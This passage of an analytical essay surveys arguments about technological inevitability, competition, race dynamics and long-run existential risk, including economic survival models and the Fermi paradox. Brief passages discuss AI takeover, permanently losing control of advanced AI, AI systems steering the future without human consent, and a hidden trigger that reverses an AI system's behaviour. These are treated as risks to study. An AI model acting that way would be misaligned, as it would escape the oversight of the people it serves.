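Mechanize, the start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, takes a much stronger view. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument goes roughly like this:

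1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, in an order that nobody designed.
2. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
3. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent its development fail.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely will have such an advantage over AI that only assists them.
5. So people will build AI that replaces workers, whatever anyone decides now.

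They also think full automation would be good and that people should therefore speed it up. That is a separate claim, because someone could accept the five steps and still be horrified by the conclusion.

Nobody, including Luke Drago in *Technocalvinism*, disputes that the telescope had to wait for ground lenses. (Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to work on behalf of individual users, so both sides have a commercial interest in the answer.) But such dependence fixes only part of the order in which technologies arrive. If lenses have to come before both telescopes and microscopes, either of the two can still come first. Drago sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them, since nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Bostrom's hope that vaccines and sensors will arrive before new biological weapons depends on the order being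 partly open in this way.

### What simultaneous invention can show

Better evidence supports the claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium.

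In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In *Convergence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes a typical example, in which at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. He concludes that if history were replayed, much the same inventions might appear in much the same order.

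Ogburn and Thomas's list can't show that much, because it leaves out everything that nobody invented. Suppose that 560 inventions were possible in some period, and that on average one person invented each of them, independently and by chance. The probability that nobody makes a given invention is then e^(−1), or about 37%. About 206 of the inventions would be made by nobody, 206 by one person and 148 by two or more. Historians could compile those 148 into a list as long as Ogburn and Thomas's, even though more than a third of the possible inventions were never made.

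Barnett and his co-founders answer this by quoting the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that single discoveries needed explaining. If he was right, the average number of independent discoveries per possible invention is well above one. At an average of three, only 5% of possible inventions would never be made.

But the people on the list were all trying to make the invention in question, and they drew on much the same science, materials and markets. Bell and Gray both wanted to build a telephone, and nobody wanted to stop them. The list is therefore good evidence that a single inventor is rarely indispensable, but weak evidence about whether a society can decline an invention. It does make the replacement argument more plausible. If a company refuses to build something that several others are close to building, the delay may be far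 shorter than two years. For example, Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart.

Barnett and colleagues give the Aztecs and the Spanish as a larger-scale example of independent development. The two peoples' ancestors had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which people in Mesoamerica put on children's toys but never used for transport, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to the lack of draught animals, but Drago points out that a person can push a cart, and that the Incas, who had llamas, used them to carry packs rather than pull carts.

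Mesoamerican societies did not use wheeled transport before the Spanish arrived, which is a counterexample to the claim that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. But it is largely consistent with Dafoe's theory, because until then those societies had no rivals that used it.

### Whether people can refuse a technology that works

Barnett and colleagues admit that countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because other fuels do the same job about as cheaply, and that clones would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries developed despite international efforts to limit them. They add that British machine designs leaked abroad in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban, and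 that American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

In both leaks, one country already had the technology and tried to keep it from others, so they are weaker evidence than they seem about whether everyone could agree not to build it. Nuclear weapons are a better case, but the record is mixed. A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a post by the AI researcher on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the world has fewer warheads than at the Cold War peak and that their owners have refrained from using them.

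Drago's best example is renewable energy. Wind and solar power couldn't compete with fossil fuels for a long time, and governments subsidised them until they could. The founders of Mechanize might say that this supports them, since they had already allowed that people can choose between substitutes. But this substitute became competitive because of the subsidies, so people can partly decide whether a dangerous technology has a safer alternative.

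Drago also argues that their thesis is unfalsifiable. The founders of Mechanize can say that a technology offered no decisive advantage both when a government pushes it ahead of its time, as with the Moon rockets, and when people could develop it but don't. This objection would defeat the thesis if we could judge advantage only in hindsight, but we can often judge it beforehand by asking what a technology will cost or which army would win with it. If people agreed in advance that a technology would be decisive and then refused it for a century, that would count against the thesis. But Barnett and colleagues offer no way to measure advantage in advance. For example, they think the advantage of cloning would come too slowly to matter, while a LessWrong commenter thinks that millions of copies of a mathematician like von Neumann would be an immense advantage, and without such a measure neither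 can show that the other is wrong.

The case for full automation relies on an example about cleaning. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago answers that AI which assists people has more potential customers and so could improve faster. In 2025 he could also point out that AI agents were still poor at working alone, but this second point has weakened as agents have improved. He may still be right that assistance remains competitive in some kinds of work, though he admits he can't guarantee it.

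So a fair amount of the argument holds. Technologies depend on earlier ones, inventors are mostly replaceable, and any country that alone refuses a technology offering a large, quick advantage puts itself at a serious disadvantage. But it doesn't follow that people will build the technology whatever anyone decides, since countries might decide together. Kulveit makes this objection, saying that Mechanize treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent, when the ability to act on a large scale can change. He describes a race between people who are building tools for coordination and people who are trying to make human labour worthless. Another commenter gives the first group almost no chance of winning, but even a small chance means the outcome isn't inevitable.

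*Human agency at stake*, another LessWrong post, describes the reply that histories of technology diverge by accident, because a few events and people have outsized effects. The details certainly diverge. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was far less useful for a script with thousands of characters than for an alphabet. This is stronger evidence against the claim that technology develops in roughly the same way everywhere than against the claim that somebody eventually builds a given machine.

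Even if somebody is bound to build a machine, the date it arrives can change. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible. Their own goal assumes that the timing can change, because they want to speed up automation so that people alive today can have its medical benefits. If a start-up can bring the date forward, others can probably delay it. One commenter compares this to a car travelling at 60 miles an hour, which will stop eventually, though its passengers care whether it brakes or hits a wall.

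The essay also barely discusses catastrophe. In his answer to Kulveit, Barnett wrote that a violent takeover by AI is possible but unlikely, and that a pause in development wouldn't make it meaningfully less likely. Either claim may be right, but the argument about telephones and aluminium supports neither.

### Assadi's evolutionary future

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, applies the idea of competition to the whole direction of history. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. This excludes competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election, and compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied. The term also covers only futures in which humanity survives.

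Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers died, moved away or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

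We have to guess what the foragers would have preferred, because they left no written record, but it seems safe to say that nobody in the Stone Age planned for farming to spread across the world. The example also shows that a direction nobody chose needn't be an existential catastrophe, since the farmers' descendants include the people who now live longer and eat better than any forager did.

Assadi's future cases are more alarming, though he admits they are highly speculative. If digital minds come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, competition might favour copies that care about little except their jobs. In an extreme version, which he takes from Bostrom, they might even stop being conscious if consciousness doesn't help them compete.

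Assadi thinks any of three conditions could, in principle, prevent such a future. One is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban a practice that gives an advantage but that nobody wants. States have grown from small bands to superpowers, but none has ruled the world. A world government might form through agreement or conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar leap by a country that already has 15% could give it nearly all of world output.

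Countries might instead coordinate without a common ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries have coordinated in a similar way to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements between military rivals are harder to make. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed land accordingly. The favoured country is now stronger and may demand more land, and it has no way to prove that it won't. Depositing money with a third party as security might help, as might automated inspection. But in a 2015 contest to write innocent-looking code that would cheat an inspection of nuclear warheads, the winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile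 material as a real warhead.

The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands had this advantage until ships could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability can't be lower than the probability of their absence:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

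With invented inputs, the result is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. This is a minimum, because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition. Assadi wants to show how confident someone has to be to dismiss the possibility, not to argue for a particular figure. To get the minimum down to 1%, you would have to put all three probabilities at about one in five.

Extinction or an AI takeover might come before any of this happens, so Assadi multiplies the result by the probability that neither does. If the chance that one of them comes first is 20%, the minimum falls from 21% to 16.8% (0.21 × 0.8). The other 4.2 points are now part of the 20% chance of extinction or an AI takeover, which are worse outcomes. The total chance that humanity fails to choose its future is therefore at least 36.8% (16.8% + 20%).

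The calculation depends on the premise that the future is unchosen whenever all three conditions are absent, which Assadi presents as optional. There are reasons to doubt it. The conditions come in degrees, and moderate coordination and a moderate defensive advantage might be enough for the few decisions that matter most. Competition might also produce a future that many people would have gladly chosen. And rich societies can keep disadvantageous practices for a long time. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer, and that constitutions and religions last for centuries without being obviously advantageous.

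He replies that this freedom may be temporary, because growth in income per person must stop at some point, and population may then catch up until most people are struggling to survive. Technology also now changes too fast for competition to weed out customs that don't suit it. An end to this freedom is plausible over thousands of years, but much less so over the next hundred. A 70% chance that the premise holds would lower the minimum from 21% to 14.7%, or to about 12% after the correction for extinction and takeover.

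Assadi leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be, and so whether it would count as an existential catastrophe. He also warns that trying to prevent such a future might be futile or might create serious risks. For example, a world government strong enough to end competition could become the permanent tyranny that Ord fears.

### A model of a race

Competition can also make a technology more dangerous even when everyone involved would prefer it to be safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this happens with AI. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* points out that the model would apply equally to any technology where the first team to succeed gets most of the benefit and teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

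Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the probability of disaster is 1 − s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

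Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to take full precautions, but then the other team could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to the other team, compared with 0.5 for losing to a safe rival. The leader therefore lowers its safety level until the other team would gain nothing by overtaking it. If the leader's level is s, overtaking is worth s − 0.2 to the other team and losing is worth 0.5s. These are equal when s is 0.4, so the leader chooses that level and the chance of disaster is 60%.

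In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster rises to 80% if enmity rises to 1, and falls to zero if enmity drops to 0.2, because the leader can then take full precautions.

Extra teams raise the chance of disaster because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that information about capabilities also raises the chance of disaster. When no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m, that level is m/(ne) for n teams, again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster when m is 0.9, an invented value.

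| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 64% | 70% |
| 5 | 1 | 82% | 85% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that a small cut in precautions may decide the race, while a team that doesn't know its rival's position is less sure that the cut would help. In the model, the harmful information is about capability, so this is not an argument against letting inspectors check the teams' precautions. The danger also falls when skill counts for more than risk-taking. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and full information, raising m from 0.9 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 45% to 23%.

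The model is greatly simplified. In it, one team takes the whole prize, precautions always slow a team down, and teams can't make deals. Dafoe notes that AI assistants have to be reasonably safe for people to buy them, which suggests that customers will pay for some precautions. But they may not pay for precautions against dangers they can't see.

The chance of disaster in this race depends heavily on things people can change, even though races are often cited as a reason for fatalism. Companies can merge, governments can become less hostile, and a treaty can penalise a team that skimps on precautions. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader gets a payoff of 0.4 and its rival gets 0.2. If both had taken full precautions, they would have got 1 and 0.5. They miss this better outcome because the trailing team has no way to commit itself to full precautions, and neither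 team can fix that alone.

### How steering could come to outweigh competition

Kulveit responds to Mechanize by citing *The Choice Transition*, an essay by Cotton-Barratt and Douglas that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from the forces that best explain what the world was like at different times: physics ten billion years ago, biological evolution ten million years ago, and the spread of culture ten thousand years ago. Each gave rise to the next without foresight. People, by contrast, can look ahead, and they already do this well on a modest scale, for instance when they plan a building or a vaccination campaign.

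People are much worse at steering the world as a whole. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that today's world is close to what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. Many people who buy cheap meat dislike factory farms, yet their purchases created the farms. Large deliberate projects, such as the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations, have had some success, but they have also had important effects that nobody expected.

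They think this would change if a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition could foresee which new forces were emerging, cared about the distant future and could coordinate well enough to act. It could then block any new forces it didn't approve of, including those that might have displaced it. They call this the choice transition, and think it very likely that somebody will eventually bring it about. A liberal democracy with well-informed voters might manage it, so a single ruler isn't necessary.

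Their confidence makes sense if the transition can't be undone, because even a small chance adds up. At 5% per century, the chance of the transition happening would be 40% after a thousand years and 92% after five thousand. But this assumes that humanity lasts that long and that the chance doesn't shrink as the world grows more complicated, though Cotton-Barratt and Douglas admit it might. It also assumes that the steering lasts. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years and then break up, with most of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable still ahead.

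AI could make competition either less or more decisive. It might help people foresee the effects of their decisions, or negotiate on their behalf without leaking their secrets. It might also intensify competition. A company today can act on its owners' values and still survive partly because its rivals are also run by people with consciences and can't expand overnight. Companies run by AI might have neither limit.

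Some people expect advanced AI systems to cooperate so well with one another that problems of competition disappear. Assadi finds the evidence for this unconvincing, and Dafoe gives reasons to doubt it. People can often guess what other people want because they share a biology and much of their culture. AI systems might have stranger goals, and a hidden trigger could reverse a system's behaviour without warning, so they might have less reason to trust each other than people do. Even if they cooperated well enough to steer the future, people might still have no say in its direction. In Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's account, AI systems may end up steering it with or without human consent.

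## Probability and economic models of long-run survival

Like the chance of a choice transition, the risk of catastrophe adds up over the centuries. A risk that seems tolerable in any one century can make long-run survival almost impossible if it persists. Whether the risk will fall therefore matters more for the distant future than how large it is today.

### Why the risk has to fall

To survive for n centuries, humanity has to survive each of them in turn. If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first century, h₂ the hazard rate in the second, and so on, then

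P(surviving n centuries) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Toby Ord puts existential risk for the current century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. If the risk halved every century instead, the chance would be about 70% and would hardly drop after that.

| Hazard rate, starting at one in six | 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1 million centuries |
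|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 83% | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | effectively zero |
| One-sixth divided by the number of the century | 83% | 60% | 41% | 9% |
| Halves every century | 83% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The middle row shows that the chance of survival can shrink towards zero, though very slowly, even if the risk falls every century. The hazard there is 1/6, then 1/12, then 1/18. The chance of survival stays above zero for ever only if the hazards of all future centuries add up to a finite total and none of them is 100%. That total is one-third when the hazard halves each century, but it grows without limit in the middle row.

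*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the same rule for continuous time. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the total future hazard, so it is above zero only if X is finite. The paper leaves out natural risks, so "for ever" means until a natural cause ends humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to last must therefore expect human-made risk to fall quickly and keep falling. We can't use the formula to determine whether it will. Its inputs are hazard rates that already account for whatever people will do about the danger, so unlike the decay rate of uranium, they depend on human choices.

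### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technical civilisations might go through a dangerous period after they learn how to destroy themselves and before they learn how to avoid it. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period now, and that the risk will become very low if we get through it.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much reducing existential risk would extend humanity's expected future. He starts with a simple model, taken from Ord, in which the risk is the same in every century. If that risk is one in six, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would guarantee one century, with five more expected after it, so the expected future would grow by exactly one century. The gain is the same at any constant risk. At one in a thousand, for example,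 the expected future rises from 999 centuries to 1,000.

Thorstad argues against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because the future could be so long. He argues that people who think the risk is high have the least reason to accept this view, since a high risk that persists means the future is probably short. If the risk is 20% per century, reducing it by a tenth in every century, to 18%, adds only five-ninths of the value of one century. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a related economic problem: the chance of extinction is itself a reason to give the future less weight, which weakens the incentive to prevent extinction.

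In the simple model, how much survival depends on us also varies with the period considered. With a constant risk of one in six per century, removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by 17 percentage points, but raises the chance of surviving ten centuries by only 3 points, from 16% to 19%. The chance of surviving forever stays at zero. If the risk starts at one in six but halves each century anyway, removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving forever from 70% to 84%.

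The time of perils therefore greatly affects the value of acting now. The next table uses Thorstad's formula to show the expected number of centuries gained by removing this century's one-in-six risk. Each row assumes that the risk stays at one in six throughout the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
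| 2 centuries | 14 | 139 | 1,389 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 33 | 324 |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

So the period of high risk has to be short and the later risk tiny, and Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect either. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. If nations united and cared about everyone, a country with 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many people to protect. It might then take the risk twenty times as seriously, but he thinks pessimists need the risk to fall by much more than that. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

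A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post of Thorstad's argument, replies that engineers routinely cut failure rates by factors of thousands. They have done so with aircraft, but they learned a lot from crashes, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”* suggests that very advanced AI might almost eliminate the danger. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of his paper because it raises too many separate questions. It is also an awkward reply for the many pessimists who consider AI the greatest risk.

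The best reply appeals to uncertainty. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either way about whether humans will last a billion years. The essay also compares two guesses at a constant annual risk, the economist Nicholas Stern's 0.1% and one at least ten times lower. The first gives an expected future of 1,000 years and the second 10,000. Someone who finds them equally credible should expect 5,500 years, most of which comes from the optimistic guess. The same reasoning applies to the time of perils hypothesis. If there is a 10% chance that the perils will last two centuries and then leave a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at one in six per century, removing this century's risk is worth about 140 centuries. Thorstad has shown that pessimists need the hypothesis, but they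 don't need to be confident in it.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is one reason to fear that the risk won't fall. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, explains that a white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, while a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but would not know how to uninvent one.

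In one of Bostrom's examples, described in *Notes*, a reader's summary, anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through a wire between two panes of glass. Somebody would soon destroy a city, and governments could not realistically ban glass. Other black balls could harm us even if nobody wanted to commit mass murder. For example, a weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a process might be profitable for its users but do disastrous damage to everyone else.

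The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need all states to cooperate.
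- People have many different motives, and at least a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The word "unless" makes this a conditional claim. It predicts disaster for a world that keeps inventing under its present institutions, and people could change those institutions. Bostrom said only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false, not that he knew it was true. He counted as "devastation" any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Humanity would probably survive a loss of that size, so devastation need not be an existential catastrophe.

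His remedy is far more preventive policing and global governance. One objection is that the policing would have to be nearly perfect. If ten people a year tried to build a bomb in the world of easy nukes and the police stopped 99% of attempts, there would still be almost a 10% chance each year that somebody succeeded. To keep the chance below 1% per century, the police could miss only one attempt in 100,000.

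A system that could do that could also suppress every opposition movement. If the wrong people controlled it, they might create a permanent tyranny. Devastation in Bostrom's sense need not be permanent, so the system could replace a disaster people might recover from with one they could not. This is a strong reason not to build such a system as a precaution, though the reason would be weaker if somebody had already found a way to make bombs from glass and wire.

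The urn metaphor also leaves out much of what people can influence, because the danger of a discovery depends partly on earlier ones. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, discusses "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover some under present institutions, but whether a particular recipe is ruinous depends on the circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if people have already built an effective shield.

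Nielsen allows that some recipes may be "dominant", meaning almost impossible to defend against in any circumstances. Humanity could then protect itself only by avoiding the branch of science that leads to them. How much humanity needs Bostrom's remedy therefore depends largely on how many recipes are dominant, which nobody knows.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Economists have suggested that existential risk could fall as people get richer, even if they don't become wiser. People who are struggling to eat will accept a dangerous job for a little more money, but as they get richer, they care more about staying alive to enjoy what they have. Some economists think pollution follows a similar pattern, called an environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a country industrialises and falling once its people can afford clean air. Aschenbrenner (2019) extended the idea to existential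 risk in an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, and later developed it with Philip Trammell.

In their 2024 model, technology A grows steadily and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they do consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a risky product. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

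The exponent α measures how fast technology raises the danger, and β measures how fast sacrifices lower it. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society whose technology doubles can therefore halve its hazard by keeping consumption at its old level and spending all the gains on safety.

How much consumption the planner will sacrifice depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra pound falls by a factor of 2^γ. At first people are poor and the planner sacrifices nothing, so the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they have more to lose and an extra pound is worth less to them, so the planner sacrifices more and more consumption, and the hazard falls.

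In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for another 25 years and then declines, eventually halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

This result requires β to be greater than α and γ to be greater than 1. If β is not greater than α, people can't keep reducing the hazard unless consumption falls towards zero, which would itself destroy civilisation. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, much like the middle row of the first table, and catastrophe is certain in the end. If γ is less than 1, people keep wanting to get richer, and the hazard settles at a constant level. Common estimates put γ above 1, but economists get them from how people behave with ordinary amounts of money, so they may not apply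 to a society hundreds of times richer.

Survival in this model depends entirely on policy. If the planner never gives up anything for safety, the hazard rises without limit and the chance of long-run survival is zero instead of 65%, even with the same technology. Nobody would follow that policy forever, so the 65-point difference overstates what is at stake. Still, it shows that growth improves safety only by making people more willing to give things up for it.

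Thorstad doubts that countries will pay enough for safety. Safety is a global public good, so a country that bears the whole cost of a precaution gets only part of the benefit. Politicians also face elections every few years. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest that existential risk may never start to fall if countries fail to coordinate, or if AI systems end up in charge with values that nobody can change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or even reverse their results. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this omits much relevant spending.

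### Whether to speed up or slow down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster progress usually improves the odds of long-run survival. If the danger comes from having certain technologies, then passing through a risky stage in ten years instead of twenty halves the time in which something can go wrong. In their illustration, jumping ahead by ten years today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping progress forever would be fatal, because the hazard would never fall. They imagine the world repeatedly reliving the hundred years since 1924. Each replay might go well, but eventually one would end in nuclear war or something as bad.

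This changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Stopping development is then the safest course. If policy stays the same, the effect of speed depends on how the yearly danger changes with it. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each stretch of progress, so if the yearly danger exactly doubles, the total danger stays the same. If it more than doubles, perhaps because researchers have less time to learn from each step, faster progress is more dangerous. Good policy can still make faster progress safer, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that in other plausible models it probably would not.

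Their result also concerns speeding up everything together, not hurrying vaccines while delaying tools for making pathogens. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is an argument against stopping all progress, but it doesn't settle whether to slow down AI.

For AI, the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that already has AI able to automate software engineering and is working towards AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In the model, which takes its figures from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of permanently losing control. The laboratory could instead spend some months on safety research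 alone and then develop AI at the original pace. Because its computing power quadruples every year, after a year's wait it would need only an eighth of that power to keep up the pace, instead of half, and could keep most of the rest on safety research.

In this scenario the plan can cut the risk from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The plan works only if safety research is reasonably productive, and nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the risk. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the central assumption, no plan can keep the monthly risk below the proposed limit without delaying development by more than a year. The 75% and 8% figures are no more reliable than the judgements behind them, but they show that a delay could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how productive the research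 is, which researchers could try to measure.

### Jones on what people should risk and spend

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction from AI people should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on γ, a parameter for how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a year of life is worth five times what a person consumes in a year, and that AI will either make everyone richer or kill everyone. If γ is 1, people should accept up to a 32% chance of death to become ten times richer, and up to 58% to become a thousand times richer. If γ is 2, the limits are 15% and 17%, and no amount of wealth would raise the limit much above 17%. Jones likewise found that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking when γ is 1, and that the acceptable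 risk is far smaller when γ is 2 or more. Even then, fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI would also help people live longer, because people would be risking their lives to gain more life rather than more money.

These conclusions describe what people would be willing to risk, but don't show that anyone has to take the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much would be worth spending to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

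His main example has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Even for people who care nothing about future generations, it is then best to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

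Jones then ran ten million simulations with different inputs. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%. Spending is not worthwhile if the risk is very small or if money does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk were 0.1% rather than 1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount in the main example would be zero.

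The model's weak point is that Jones had to assume how well the spending works. He makes a good case for spending the money if it reduces the risk, but his model provides no evidence that it does. He also models a single decision-maker who pays for safety and gets the full benefit. A company that spent 15.8% of its income on safety might fall behind its rivals, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

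### The silent sky

Some people think humanity is probably doomed for reasons that don't depend on any particular technology. One argument starts from the observation that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, even though the universe contains a vast number of stars and a civilisation that spread between them should be visible from far away. The economist Robin Hanson concluded in a 1990s essay that at least one step between dead matter and such a civilisation must be extremely improbable. He called this obstacle the Great Filter.

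The filter may be behind us, if life almost never begins or almost never gets beyond single cells, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always destroy themselves. Bostrom has said that he hopes never to hear of life on Mars, because if life began independently on two planets in one solar system, its origin is probably not the filter, which makes it more likely that the filter is ahead of us. Sagan, in a 1978 passage quoted by Nielsen, considered whether all technical civilisations might be fated to destroy themselves, but thought such despair premature.

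Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that we should not be very surprised to find no other civilisations. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for the chance of each step needed to produce one. In one of the paper's examples, with nine steps and 100 billion stars, a one-in-ten chance at each step gives an expected 100 civilisations and makes an empty galaxy almost impossible. But if all we know is that each chance lies between zero and one in five, the probability of an empty galaxy is about 21%, because several of the chances may be very low at once. Using ranges based on scientific uncertainty, they put the probability that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%.

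This greatly weakens the case for a filter ahead of us. Suppose that before looking at the sky, we think there is a 5% chance that nearly all civilisations destroy themselves. If we were also 99% sure that civilisations often arise, the silence would raise that 5% to 84%, because hardly anything else could explain it. If we instead thought there was a 60% chance that they almost never arise, the silence would raise it only to 8%. The inputs are invented, but the second case better reflects how little biologists know about how life began.

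A filter ahead of us would mean that other civilisations had fared badly, but we would not know what they had tried. It therefore would not show that our fate is fixed whatever we do, as the Idle Argument assumes.

### The doomsday argument

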